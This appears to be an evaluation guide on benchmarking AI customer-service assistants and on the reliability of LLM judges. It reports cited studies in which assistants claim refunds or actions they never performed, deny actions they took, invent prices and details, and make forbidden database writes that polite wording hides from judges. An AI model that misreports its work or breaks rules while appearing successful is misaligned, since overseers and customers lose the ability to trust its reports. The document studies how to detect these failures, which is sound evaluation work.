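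Liu replayed the recorded actions and graded the missing dialogues under the benchmark's own rule. Generalist's success rate rose from 0.30 to 0.43, which closed the overall gap, although it still trailed for seven of the nine models, mostly by small margins. Most of the rise came from tasks whose correct outcome is an unchanged database, which an agent can pass by doing nothing, so the rise overstates how much good work had gone uncounted. On tasks that required a change, the rate rose from 0.28 to 0.33, and those gains were real because each of the 23 newly passing dialogues contained the required change. HAL's maintainers reproduced the fault and added a warning to the leaderboard, but the published scores had not changed as of early November 2026.

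The travel company's test could have the same fault. Assistant A books the hotel and stops, while B asks whether it can help with anything else, which gives the simulated user a question to answer with its stop marker. Suppose the grader never ran on 15 of A's 45 failures, and 12 of those contain a correct booking. A would then have 267 successes to B's 255, and the two would have appeared tied only because A stops after booking. Liu's remedy is to report, next to every success rate, the share of dialogues that the grader scored.

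The company should also score both assistants with the same version of the grader. When Liu regraded 800 old airline dialogues with a newer version of τ²-bench, 77 verdicts changed, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass, and two models swapped places in the ranking.

### Broken rules behind a correct final state

In τ-bench, an agent can break a service rule and still get full reward. A violation lowers the reward only if it alters the final database or leaves required text out of the agent's messages. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) therefore overstates the penalty when it states that an agent that breaks any rule gets zero reward, even if it fulfils the request.

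*Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) studied assistants that changed the database without first looking up the facts that the rules depend on, but still got the right result. For example, an airline allows customers to cancel within 24 hours of booking. A customer says they booked this morning, and the assistant cancels without checking the date. The final state is correct because the customer was telling the truth. In another example, a caller to a clinic mentions being a Gold member, and nearly every model tested calculates the discounted price without looking up the membership. These omissions do no harm when customers are honest, but a dishonest customer could exploit them.

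To count near misses, the researchers used a language model to turn the airline's written rules into short programs, one for each tool that changes the database. Each program looks up the information its rule requires, such as the booking date. For every change in a finished dialogue, the researchers ran the matching program and searched the assistant's earlier tool calls for the same or an equivalent lookup. If they found none, they counted the change as a near miss. They tested six models on 50 airline tasks, four times each, and found near misses in 8% to 17% of the runs that changed the database. The check the assistants skipped most often was whether a new flight was available before moving a customer onto it.

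The count depends on how well those programs search. One of the researchers labelled about 400 runs of two models by hand and found near misses in 7% of each model's runs. Search code written by Claude Sonnet 4 reproduced those labels exactly, while code written by GPT-5.1-Codex flagged 17% and 20% of runs, mostly false alarms. The method also leaves out rules about confirmation and about what the assistant may disclose. Counting individual changes instead of whole runs gives higher figures. In *PolicyGuide* (2026), a standard agent skipped a required lookup for 25.4% of the changes it made in passing airline runs and 47.6% in passing retail runs.

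Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, cast a wider net. They call a dialogue a corrupt success if it earns the τ-bench reward but fails any of six conditions:

- the assistant's actions follow the service rules;
- what it tells the customer about the rules is true;
- it did what it says it did;
- the prices, dates and other data it gives match what the tools returned;
- it respects the customer's stated wishes;
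- it answers every direct question, or explains why it can't.

GPT-5, acting as judge, marked each condition 1 or 0, having read the rules, the full record of the dialogue and the correct result. The stricter score, which the researchers call gated utility, is the τ-bench reward multiplied by all six marks, so one 0 is enough to cancel the success. It cut every model's success rate:

| Model | Retail, τ-bench reward | Retail, gated | Airline, τ-bench reward | Airline, gated |
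|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes were corrupt, depending on the model and the domain. In retail, Mistral beat Kimi by seven points on the original reward but lost by eleven on the gated one, partly because Mistral had made up prices, confirmation numbers and flight details across the two domains. Two assistants with equal original rewards could differ just as much on the gated one. All three models had perfect scores for tone, so tone did not show which dialogues were corrupt.

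These percentages are much higher than the 8% to 17% in *Near-Miss*, mainly because they cover more kinds of violation. *Near-Miss* counts skipped lookups, whereas a corrupt success can also result from misquoting a rule or ignoring a question. The models and denominators differ too. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) reports still higher rates on a later version of the benchmark, with at least one violation in 123 of 164 runs by GLM-4.7-Flash and 151 of 163 by Qwen3-30B-A3B. However, those totals include failed runs.

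The corrupt-success figures depend on an LLM judge, GPT-5, which graded its own dialogues as well as the others. The researchers checked all 131 corrupt successes in the airline domain by hand and confirmed 94% to 95% of them, so few were false positives. But they reviewed only the dialogues the judge had flagged, so we don't know how many violations it missed. The gate also treats every violation alike, though a company would probably be less willing to reject an assistant for describing a refund rule slightly loosely than for issuing an unauthorised refund.

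### Stricter definitions of success

Instead of asking a judge to look for violations afterwards, developers can write more of the requirements into the success metric. Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026), in *CRM-Agent-Bench*, do this for 555 customer-service and business tasks. Each task has its own list of checks, drawn from six types:

- which actions the assistant has to complete;
- the details it has to supply with them, such as the right account number;
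- the order of the actions;
- what the assistant has to tell the customer;
- what the database should contain at the end;
- what must not happen, including forbidden actions and changes to protected records.

The dialogue succeeds only if it passes every check on the list. Programs run most of the checks. An LLM judge assesses only what the assistant told the customer, and it can't overturn a failed check of another type.

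One task in CRM-Agent-Bench involves a transfer from a frozen account. If the assistant attempts the transfer and the software refuses it, the balances don't change, so a final-state metric would pass the assistant. CRM-Agent-Bench fails it for the attempt. In one run, the assistant processed a $15.50 checkout twice. Its reply was fine, and it had taken the right actions in the right order, but the customer's loyalty balance was 310 points instead of 155. Only the database check caught the error. Stricter metrics therefore supplement final-state scoring rather than replace it. Across the 16 systems tested, the assistant gave a satisfactory reply but failed the task in 650 runs, about a tenth of all runs on tasks with a reply check.

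A strict metric catches only the failures its checks cover. Only 165 of the 555 tasks forbid anything, and only 200 check the database. Avoiding what is forbidden is also weak evidence of success, since an assistant can do that by doing very little. On those 165 tasks, the systems avoided everything forbidden in 91.2% of runs but met all the requirements in only 66.8%. Each extra check also gives the developers another chance to make a mistake like the $1,628 one, or to fail an assistant that took a sensible route nobody had thought of.

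Strict scoring can also produce ties. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each completed exactly 451 tasks, but on the 73 payment tasks the two GPT models succeeded 95.9% of the time and Claude 87.7%. That difference would matter to a company whose customers mostly want help with payments, although some of it may be luck because each task was run only once.

For the hotel assistants, three checks would cover the most likely problems: the assistant made exactly one new booking, changed no other booking, and searched for rooms before booking. Confirmation from the customer is harder for a program to check, because "yes please" might refer to the room, the price or the offer of breakfast. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* describes a workaround in which the assistant requests permission through a tool, so that the log records the request and the answer as data.

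### Rereading the tied pairs

Checks can only cover errors that somebody expected. To find the rest, and to learn what the judge was responding to, people have to read some of the dialogues. The travel company could proceed as follows:

1. Sample the 237 pairs in three groups: those in which the judge preferred B, those in which it preferred A, and those with a tie or split verdict. If the company rereads only B's wins, it will find A's errors and overlook B's.
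2. Give the readers the customer's goal, the service rules, the transcript, every tool call with its result, and the final database. Keep back the judge's verdict, the success score and the name of the assistant.
3. Have the readers list the task-relevant errors in each dialogue separately, noting the turn and the rule or fact involved. The six conditions for a corrupt success make a good checklist.
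4. Record everything else that distinguishes the two dialogues, such as warmth, phrasing and offers of further help, as manner.
5. Fix these labels, then reveal the judge's verdicts and count.

Banerjee and colleagues used a similar blind procedure to audit 16 runs. The blinding will be imperfect for the hotel assistants, because a reader will soon recognise B by its warmth. That is one reason to ask the reader to identify a specific turn and rule for every error, instead of giving an overall impression.

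Extra length can be an error or a matter of manner. If the customer has to repeat the dates because the assistant ignored them, that is an error. Three extra friendly sentences are a matter of manner, even though some customers will find them tedious.

An assistant's tool calls are better evidence of what it did than its closing message. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a benchmark in which agents have to follow a long company handbook, reports that nearly every failed run ended with the agent confidently stating that it had complied, often citing the sections it had broken. The record of tool calls may need cleaning too. Liu found that in 68% of HAL's 2,334 public airline records, the grader had added the correct actions to the list of what the assistant did. In 58 of those records, the assistant had called no tools, yet the record showed a complete, correct sequence. Taking the calls from the model's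 own output avoids this problem. AgentPex, the tool that Sharma, Barke and Zorn describe in *Willful Disobedience*, can help draw up the list of rules. It extracts them from an assistant's instructions and checks whole dialogues against them.

The expert review by Vaghasiya and colleagues took about 10.8 minutes of annotator time per task. At that rate, 80 pairs, or 160 dialogues, would take about 29 hours. Suppose the company rereads that many and finds the following:

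| Judge's verdict | Pairs | Reread | Error only in A | Error only in B | Errors in both | Errors in neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B preferred | 135 | 40 | 14 | 4 | 2 | 20 |
| A preferred | 48 | 20 | 1 | 9 | 2 | 8 |
| Tie or split | 54 | 20 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 12 |

The company reread a different share of each group, so it has to scale the rows up before adding them. The 14 errors in the first row, for instance, stand for 14 × 135 / 40, or about 47 pairs. Over all 237 pairs, A alone made an error in about 58 and B alone in about 43. This suggests B makes slightly fewer errors, but the 95% margin on the 15-pair difference is about ±26, so the difference could easily be chance.

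The finding about manner is clearer. In half of the reread pairs that B won, neither dialogue contained a task-relevant error. Extrapolating to the 237 pairs, about 119 had no such errors in either dialogue, and the judge preferred B in 57% of those and A in 16%. Unless the readers missed something, only manner can explain that gap.

The cause is less certain in the other pairs. When A skipped a confirmation and the judge preferred B, the judge may have detected the omission, or it may have missed it and preferred B's tone. The four reread pairs in which the judge preferred B although only B had made an error are worth checking again, because the judge either missed the error or gave it less weight than B's manner.

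The company should also read all 27 pairs in which both assistants scored 0, because that is where it would find ungraded dialogues and mistakes in the stored results.

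## Checking whether the judge notices failed and forbidden actions

Im describes a τ²-bench dialogue in which an airline customer asks an assistant to cancel a reservation. The airline's rules don't allow the cancellation, but the assistant makes it anyway, and the conversation ends smoothly and politely. Im found that final-state scoring failed the dialogue and an LLM judge passed it. The cancellation is a forbidden write, meaning a change to the database that the service rules did not allow. If the travel company's judge overlooks such actions, its preference for assistant B is weak evidence about whether B can be trusted with bookings.

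### Four evaluators and two human readers

Im tested GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini as assistants on 50 airline tasks and 40 retail tasks. Each model attempted every task three times under each of four software configurations, which produced 2,160 dialogues. Im scored every dialogue with four methods: final-state scoring, an LLM judge (GPT-4.1 mini), the same judge with the service rules added to its prompt, and a simple check of whether the assistant changed the database when it should have.

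Comparing automatic evaluators with one another can't show which is right, so two people labelled 120 of the dialogues. They answered three questions about each:

- Did the assistant handle a legitimate request correctly, or properly refuse an illegitimate one?
- Did it follow the service rules?
- Was its decision to write to the database, or not to, correct?

The annotators worked separately and saw neither the stored result nor any evaluator's verdict. They agreed about the task in 84% of dialogues and about the decision to write in 75%, but about the rules in only 65%. They then met to clarify the criterion for rule-following, answered that question again, and agreed in 74% of dialogues. Cohen's kappa stayed at about 0.31 because both now answered "yes" more often, which raised the agreement expected by chance. They settled the remaining disagreements together. Im also repeated the comparison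 using only labels on which the two had agreed independently, and the main results for the task and the decision to write held.

The sample was chosen to cover different domains, configurations and patterns of disagreement among the evaluators, so Im weighted the percentages to represent all 2,160 dialogues. Counts out of 120 or fewer are unweighted.

### A judge that passes almost everything

The judge's 98.2% agreement with itself and its 56.2% agreement with final-state scoring both reflect how rarely it failed a dialogue. It passed 929 (92.3%) of the 1,007 dialogues that final-state scoring failed, and it failed only 17 that final-state scoring passed.

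Those counts imply that the judge passed about 96% of dialogues. Two sets of random verdicts with that pass rate would match about 92% of the time, so the 98.2% match is only about six points above chance. An evaluator that passed every dialogue without reading it would have agreed with final-state scoring 53.4% of the time, only three points less than the judge did.

The human labels show that the judge was usually the one in error:

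| Evaluator | Agreement with people on the task | False passes | False fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-state scoring | 81.8% | 7.0% | 11.2% |
| Check on writes | 76.6% | 21.6% | 1.9% |
| LLM judge with rules | 62.2% | 37.8% | 0.0% |
| LLM judge | 58.4% | 39.9% | 1.8% |

The last two columns are shares of all dialogues, so they understate how often the judge missed a failure. People marked about 43% of the dialogues as failures, and the judge wrongly passed 39.9% of all dialogues, so it missed more than nine failures in ten. Final-state scoring missed about one in six. It was also more likely than the judge to fail a good dialogue, such as when a stored answer is wrong.

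The judge had read shortened transcripts, which might have left out evidence it needed. Of the 120 labelled dialogues, 57 were longer than the limit. But when Im gave the judge all 120 full transcripts, only eight verdicts changed.

None of the four evaluators judged rule-following well. They agreed with people 59.5% to 67.2% of the time, while answering "compliant" every time would have scored 68.8%. Because the annotators disagreed with each other, this is the least certain part of the study, and the results don't support ranking the four evaluators. Im suggests turning each rule into a condition that a program can check against the record of the dialogue. *PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) did this for 16 of the 20 rules in a simulated flight-booking service. It used an LLM judge for the other four, including whether the customer had explicitly confirmed.

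### Confident wording

Assistants often describe failures as successes. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 τ²-bench dialogues from eight model families. In 616 of the 1,730 failures, the assistant claimed in its last message to have completed something it had not, such as a refund that never reached the database. These false successes, as Advani calls them, made up almost half of the failures in the airline and retail domains.

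Advani asked five judges to score about 295 dialogues under five prompts. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher failure score than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing would give 0.5. The best result was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it could not see the assistant's last message. The same model scored 0.58 when it saw the whole dialogue, and 0.63 when it was also given the full task specification, including the actions the assistant should have taken.

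The judges rated honest failures, in which the assistant admitted that it couldn't do something, as much more likely to have failed than false successes, in which it wrongly claimed to have succeeded, so they penalised assistants that told the truth. However, the 0.64 figure comes from the hardest comparison, which leaves out the honest failures that judges recognised more easily, so it is not a limit on how well judges can detect failures in general. All five judges are also older models.

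A simple classifier based on word frequencies did much better, with an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks outside its training data. When Advani used each method to select 10% of dialogues for human review, the classifier found 72% of the false successes and the best judge found 13%. But a classifier trained on airline dialogues and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, scored only about 0.67, so the travel company would have to train a classifier on labelled failures from its own service.

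Misleading messages can also hide an action. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) found that banking assistants almost never claimed to have done something they hadn't. In 26.1% of the 287 dialogues with a violation, though, two judges agreed that the assistant had denied an action it had just carried out. The scripted customer's next message assumed that the assistant had refused, which may have encouraged the denials. A hotel assistant could similarly cancel a booking while telling the customer that cancellation was impossible, and a judge that relied on the message would credit it with a correct refusal.

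Weak judges can also be too harsh. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), a small Mistral model read τ-bench dialogues and marked 97% as failures, including all 64 successes. The paper notes that a success can end with the same polite handover to a human as a failure, since some tasks require no change to the database. In those cases the judge needs to know what the task required and what the database contains.

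### The one-bit write check

Im's check on writes uses exactly that kind of information. For each dialogue, it compares whether the task expected a write with whether one occurred:

| | The assistant wrote to the database | The assistant did not write |
|---|---|---|
| **The task expects a write** | Correct action | Missed action |
| **The task expects no write** | Forbidden write | Correct refusal |

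The benchmark's stored list of required actions determines whether each task should involve a write, and the tool log records whether one went through. The check uses no language model, so it always gives the same result for the same dialogue. A live service has no stored list, but its developers could specify which types of request should lead to a change. For example, a request to cancel a non-refundable hotel room should leave the database unchanged.

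The labelled sample contained 11 forbidden writes. The judge passed all 11, whether or not its prompt included the service rules. Final-state scoring failed all 11 because the writes had left the database in the wrong state, and the one-bit check also caught every one.

The check's perfect score on forbidden writes is partly a result of how Im defined them. A write counted as forbidden when the annotators found the decision to write wrong and the task had not expected a write, which is the condition the check tests. Its results on the other dialogues are more informative. The annotators found the decision to write wrong in 53 dialogues, and the check caught 24 of them: the 11 forbidden writes and 13 in which a required write was missing. Final-state scoring caught 40, and the judge caught eight. In 25 of the 29 dialogues the check missed, the assistant made an expected write but got its content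 or timing wrong, so the check would also pass a hotel booking for the wrong dates. The check also failed six of the 67 dialogues in which the annotators had found the decision correct.

With the benchmark's ordinary assistant, forbidden writes occurred in 58 of 300 airline dialogues (19.3%) but only 2 of 240 retail dialogues (0.8%). According to Im, the likely reason is that many airline tasks ask for something the rules forbid, while few retail tasks do. The travel company's 300 tasks are all requests to book a hotel, so they would rarely reveal an assistant that gives in too easily to forbidden requests. The company should add tasks in which the correct outcome is a refusal.

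### A stronger judge, with and without the rules

GPT-4.1 mini is a small, old model, so GPT-4.1 and the newer reasoning model GPT-5.6 Sol also judged the 120 labelled dialogues. This time every judge read the full transcript. A dialogue is fully correct if the annotators answered "yes" to all three questions.

| Evaluator | Agreement with people on the task | Forbidden writes passed, out of 11 | Fully correct dialogues failed, out of 55 |
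|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 60.4% | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with rules | 61.5% | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.7% | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with rules | 61.5% | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.7% | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with rules | 58.0% | 0 | 40 |
| One-bit check | 76.6% | 0 | 2 |
| Final-state scoring | 81.8% | 0 | 9 |

Without the rules, Sol was clearly better than GPT-4.1 mini, but it still passed 6 of the 11 forbidden writes. It misjudged about a quarter of the dialogues, but its overall pass rate was almost correct because false passes (13.1%) and false fails (13.2%) nearly cancelled out. Comparing only the judge's pass rate with the true success rate would therefore miss these errors. Sol's agreement with people was also no higher than the one-bit check's. The difference was −2.9 points, with a 95% interval from −14.0 to +8.2, which is too wide to show that the two are equally good.

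With the rules, Sol caught every forbidden write, but it also rejected 40 of the 55 fully correct dialogues. It made no false passes on the task question. However, it passed only about 15% of dialogues, so a company that sent every rejected dialogue for human review would have to read the other 85% or so.

Some of that strictness may come from a different standard. After their meeting, the annotators judged rule-following by the state at the end of the conversation and forgave missteps that the assistant had corrected. A judge with the full rules may count those missteps as failures. Im doesn't report how many of the 40 rejections were for this reason.

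These counts are small. If the cases were independent, 6 passes out of 11 would be compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from 23% to 83%. Im was one of the two annotators, and the other was a colleague at the same company. All three judges came from OpenAI, and only the oldest and smallest read all 2,160 dialogues. The study is good evidence that a judge can miss serious failures while giving very consistent verdicts, but its percentages shouldn't be applied to other judges.

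### Newer judges comparing two systems

*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) tested more recent judges on about 3,700 τ²-bench dialogues from 25 configurations of 14 models. The main judge, Claude Opus 4.8, saw the customer's goal and the tool calls, and its prompt put rule-following and task resolution first. It did much better than Im's small judge, but 20.0% of the dialogues it accepted had still failed, compared with 40.2% of all dialogues. Its AUROC for separating successes from failures was 0.73.

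The judge ranked the 25 configurations in nearly the same order as the benchmark's reward did, with a rank correlation of 0.94. But when two configurations were within 10 percentage points of each other on reward, it favoured the one with the lower reward 31% of the time, compared with less than 1% for pairs further apart. Noise in the rewards probably explains some of the reversals among close pairs. The hotel assistants are tied at 85%, so they are in the range where this kind of judge is least reliable. Averaging four judges didn't help, because they tended to get the same pairs wrong. Leaving pairs unranked when the judge's scores were too close to call cut the error rate to 14.8% of the pairs that were ranked.

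A judge's mistakes matter more in a comparison if they affect one system more than the other. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, four judges read 1,240 older τ-bench dialogues along with the service rules. In retail, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded in 71.1% of dialogues and GPT-4o in 62.0%, but GPT-6 Sol, acting as judge, put GPT-4o ahead by 17.8 points.

The main reason seems to be the rule against sending a message and a tool call in the same turn. Claude broke it in every dialogue, while GPT-4o broke it in 43% of its successful retail dialogues, and far fewer times per dialogue. GPT-6 Sol cited the rule in 31.7% of its rejections of successful Claude dialogues and in none of its rejections of successful GPT-4o dialogues. Across both systems, it rejected 79% of the dialogues that had earned the reward. A company using this judge only to find out which assistant completes more tasks would have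 chosen the one that completes fewer.

The other three judges erred the other way. On the same tasks, they accepted Claude's failed dialogues 17 to 23 percentage points more often than GPT-4o's, which exaggerated Claude's lead in retail. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most balanced of the four judges, but both its error rates were still between 25% and 28%. Requiring three of the four judges to accept a dialogue brought the judged gap to within 0.5 points of the real one in retail and 2.7 points in airline. This worked because the judges' errors ran in opposite directions. The results from Bodhwani and colleagues' judges show that this can't be assumed.

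### From verdicts to preferences

The hotel judge chooses between two dialogues with the same goal rather than passing or failing each one, so none of the error rates above can be converted into a win rate. A direct comparison might make a violation easier to notice. If A refuses to cancel a non-refundable room and B cancels it, the contrast draws attention to which was right. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) argues that a judge can tell two dialogues apart by comparing them even when it would give both the same label separately, for example when both are acceptable but only one bases its answer on what the tools returned.

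However, a judge comparing two dialogues can still lack the information it needs. If it doesn't know the cancellation rules, it can't tell whether A was right to refuse, and it may find B more helpful. A judge misled by "your room has been cancelled" in a single dialogue could also be misled by it in a pair. *BabelJudge* (2026) names other errors a judge can make when comparing two records of an assistant's actions. It may prefer the longer record even if the extra steps add nothing, or fail to notice that one assistant called a tool that doesn't exist or passed a wrong value to a real one.

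In the 237 hotel pairs in which both assistants succeeded, both final databases were correct, so a forbidden write that left the wrong final state can't have influenced the preference, though the dialogues could still contain violations that the final state doesn't show. The 36 pairs in which only one assistant succeeded are a better test of whether the judge notices failure. The judge chose a winner in 30 of them. If it picked the successful assistant in 17 of those 30 (57%), the 95% interval would run from about 39% to 74%, which is compatible with both guessing and a fairly useful judge.

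The company can get a clearer answer by using the method in *BabelJudge*, which is to make pairs with a known right choice. For example, the company could copy 100 successful dialogues and damage each copy by changing the date in the booking call or adding a cancellation that the rules forbid. The assistant's messages would stay the same, so the judge could find the error only in the tool calls. The judge should compare each original with its damaged copy in both orders, first without the service rules and then with them. If it picks the original in about half of the pairs, it isn't detecting the errors. The company should also have the judge pass or fail some undamaged dialogues to check whether it is too strict, because a judge that would fail both dialogues in a pair can still pick the better one.

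## Finding out what the judge's preference responds to

The travel company reread some of its tied hotel pairs and estimated that neither assistant had made a task-relevant error in about 119 of the 237. The judge preferred B in 57% of those 119 and A in 16%. Manner is the likely reason, but B writes more than A, sounds warmer, compliments the choice of hotel and asks a closing question. The company needs to know which of these differences the judge responds to, and whether people respond to them too.

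### Similar success, clear preference

The hotel and restaurant study by Shoaeinaeini and colleagues closely resembles the company's problem. They simulated 9,000 dialogues in which the user had one of ten personality traits, such as extraverted, anxious or disagreeable, and showed it without naming it. The assistant came in three versions:

- a neutral version, which received no information about personality;
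- a cue-adapting version, with instructions to adjust to whatever personality the conversation revealed;
- a labelled version, whose prompt named the user's trait and described it.

Each version ran on GPT-4o, Qwen3-Next-80B and Gemini 2.0 Flash. A program counted a dialogue as successful if the final booking call contained the correct details. Two LLM judges, Gemma 4 and GPT-5-mini, read 3,000 pairs of dialogues for each comparison and chose the system that the user would probably find more satisfying. Their instructions were to ignore task success and not to favour shorter dialogues.

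| System | Success, restaurants | Success, hotels | Success, average | Judged truthfulness (1 to 5) | Wins and losses against neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 78.07% | 91.53% | 84.8% | 4.71 | – |
| Cue-adapting | – | – | about 85.2% | 4.61 | 60% to 35% |
| Labelled | 82.80% | 88.87% | 85.8% | 4.54 | 57% to 39% |

The overall success rate of 85.27% implies about 85.2% for the cue-adapting system, whose rate the paper does not report separately. When the judges compared the two adapting systems directly, they preferred the cue-adapting one by 52% to 43%.

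On average, the three systems were nearly tied. With 3,000 dialogues per system, chance alone could produce a gap of about 1.8 points. But chance doesn't easily explain the differences within two domains. With the label, success rose by 4.7 points for restaurants (95% margin about ±2.8) and fell by 2.7 points for hotels (about ±2.1), if the dialogues are independent. Shoaeinaeini and colleagues suggest that restaurants leave more room for a tailored recommendation because the choice depends on cuisine, price and ambience, while the choice of a hotel depends mostly on location, star rating and number of rooms. Two domains are too few to test that idea. The hotel result still matters to a company that books only hotels, because the judges preferred the labelled version to the neutral one overall even though it completed fewer hotel bookings.

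### Truthfulness and hostile users

The judges scored truthfulness using a list of the fields in the database. They counted any specific claim as invented if neither those fields nor the dialogue supported it. For example, if the database has no information about noise, an assistant that promises a nervous guest a quiet room has invented that claim.

The average drops in truthfulness are small, but both are statistically significant and appear under each judge separately. They are concentrated in a few groups of users. With extraverted users, the labelled system scored 3.93 for truthfulness, against 4.52 for the neutral one. With users high in openness (curious and imaginative people), it scored 3.95 against 4.56. The judges also preferred the labelled system most often with these same groups, by 73% to 26% and 82% to 17%.

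The judges were consistent, because the comparison prompt was about satisfaction. A customer who can't see the database may well be satisfied with an invented detail until they arrive at the hotel and find it's false. But a win rate from such a prompt can't be used as a measure of overall quality.

The truthfulness scores need an independent check too, since they came from the same two judges. A chattier dialogue contains more claims to question, and a judge might mark it down for that alone. Comparing a sample of claims with the database would show whether the scores are accurate. The judges also gave the cue-adapting system higher marks than the neutral one for meeting the user's requirements (4.53 against 4.41) and for supplying the requested information (4.72 against 4.64), so better service may explain part of the preference.

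The judges don't simply reward adaptation. With disagreeable users, the labelled system lost to the neutral one by 68% to 32%, because Qwen3 and Gemini copied the user's hostility. GPT-4o did not, and its labelled version won by 71% to 28% for restaurants but lost by 55% to 42% for hotels. On a separate scale for how well the assistant fitted its manner to the user, the judges rated the labelled system far higher with disagreeable users (3.17 against 1.29), so they recognised the adaptation but still preferred the politer assistant.

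The labelled system also lost with introverted users (38% to 55%) and with users closed to new experience (42% to 49%). Those users wrote seven or eight words per turn, while the others averaged between 12 and 37. The cue-adapting system beat the neutral one with both groups. Many hotel customers write that briefly, so an assistant that relies on a fixed label for their personality may do worse than one that responds to what they type.

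### What the human check adds

Shoaeinaeini and colleagues had two paid annotators rate each of 175 pairs by the criteria in the judges' prompt: helpfulness, tone, responsiveness, clarity and fit to the user's style, but not task success. The annotators agreed with the judges more often than with each other (59.0% against 47.4%). Ties account for much of the disagreement. The annotators answered "about the same" in 22% of ratings, while Gemma 4 called a tie in 0.6% of pairs and GPT-5-mini in 7.4%. When both judges picked the same winner and the annotator also picked one, the annotator's choice matched theirs 83.2% of the time.

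A judge that rarely calls ties can show a larger preference than people have. Suppose people prefer B in 48 of 100 pairs, prefer A in 30 and see no difference in 22. If the judge gives 15 of those 22 to B and 7 to A, B's lead grows from 18 pairs to 26. The company should let its judge call ties and compare its tie rate with that of human readers.

Both annotators agreed with each other against a judge in only seven or eight of the 175 pairs. This makes the judges look more reliable than they may be, because the annotators gave the same answer in only about 83 pairs. The annotators were also observers who had not booked anything themselves. Shoaeinaeini and colleagues describe the judges' verdicts as "presumed satisfaction", which describes the annotators' answers equally well. The check is good evidence that the judges read these dialogues much as an outside reader would, but not evidence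 of whether an anxious traveller would have felt reassured.

### Length

B's dialogues are longer than A's, and older research often found that LLM judges favour longer text. Recent results conflict, partly because the tests measure different things.

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, four judges compared summaries of news articles, and the longer summary won 74% of the decided pairs. The researchers then made every summary about a tenth as long as its article, which cut the average gap between winner and loser from 13 or 14 words to about one. The longer summary still won 57% of the time. A one-word difference can hardly explain that, so the judges were probably responding to something other than length. This may also explain part of the original 74%, because a longer summary can contain more information.

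A cleaner test keeps the content fixed. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five judges 50 pairs of answers in which one was about 2.8 times as long as the other but had the same content. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, so 0 means no preference:

| Judge | Preference for the longer answer | Preference for formatted text |
|---|---|---|
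| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

With 50 pairs, chance could easily explain Claude's −0.12 but not Llama's +0.44. When the shorter answer had been cut off, all five judges preferred the complete one in at least 88% of pairs, so even the judges that didn't favour longer answers could recognise missing content.

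Norman and colleagues seem to contradict this. Across 21 judges, they found a correlation of at most about 0.01 between the difference in length and the verdict. Llama 3.3 70B, the judge with the strongest preference for length in Soumik's test, had a correlation of 0.001. However, Norman and colleagues used ordinary chatbot answers that differed in content as well as length. If a judge favours padding but the longer answers are sometimes worse, the two effects can cancel out. They also used a single judging prompt, so their result may not hold for other prompts.

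The newest judges may even penalise padding. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) took pairs of answers to maths and science questions and added redundant sentences to the better one. They counted how often this changed the verdict, then subtracted how often the verdict changed when they resent the original prompt. All five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, penalised the padded answer often enough for the researchers to call it a bias. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, rewarded padding. If the hotel judge resembles the 2026 models, B may be winning despite its length. But B's extra sentences are courtesies, and a judge may treat those differently from redundant sentences in a maths solution.

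### Warmth, flattery and polish

Flattery is the feature closest to B's compliment about the hotel. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions that express an opinion and produced two answers to each, one of them effusively agreeing with the user. Three LLM judges chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. This is strong evidence of a gap between judges and people, because the researchers varied only one feature and showed people the same pairs. However, the study tested single answers rather than dialogues, its judges are now old, and effusively agreeing with someone's view of modern art is stronger flattery than telling them they have picked a nice hotel.

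An emotional tone doesn't always help an answer. Lukassen and colleagues tested judges on answers rewritten in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, with the same conclusion and approximate length. Tone affected the verdicts of the 2026 judges no less than those of the 2024 judges. The study also tested typed decision models, a new and much cheaper kind of judge that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. When the better of two answers had an emotional tone, a typical model of this kind fell from 99% accuracy to 42%, so the tone counted heavily against the answer. A cheerful tone may seem out of place in an explanation of a sum but not in a hotel assistant's reply. The rewriting may also have made some answers less clear, which would explain why a few rewrites changed the verdict of almost every LLM judge and others changed almost none.

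Formatting matters if one assistant writes lists and the other writes sentences. The right-hand column of the table above gives Soumik's results for pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other with headings, bold type or lists. In a sample of 30 pairs, four of the five judges chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. The human sample is small, but the gap between the humans and the most extreme judges is too wide for that alone to explain.

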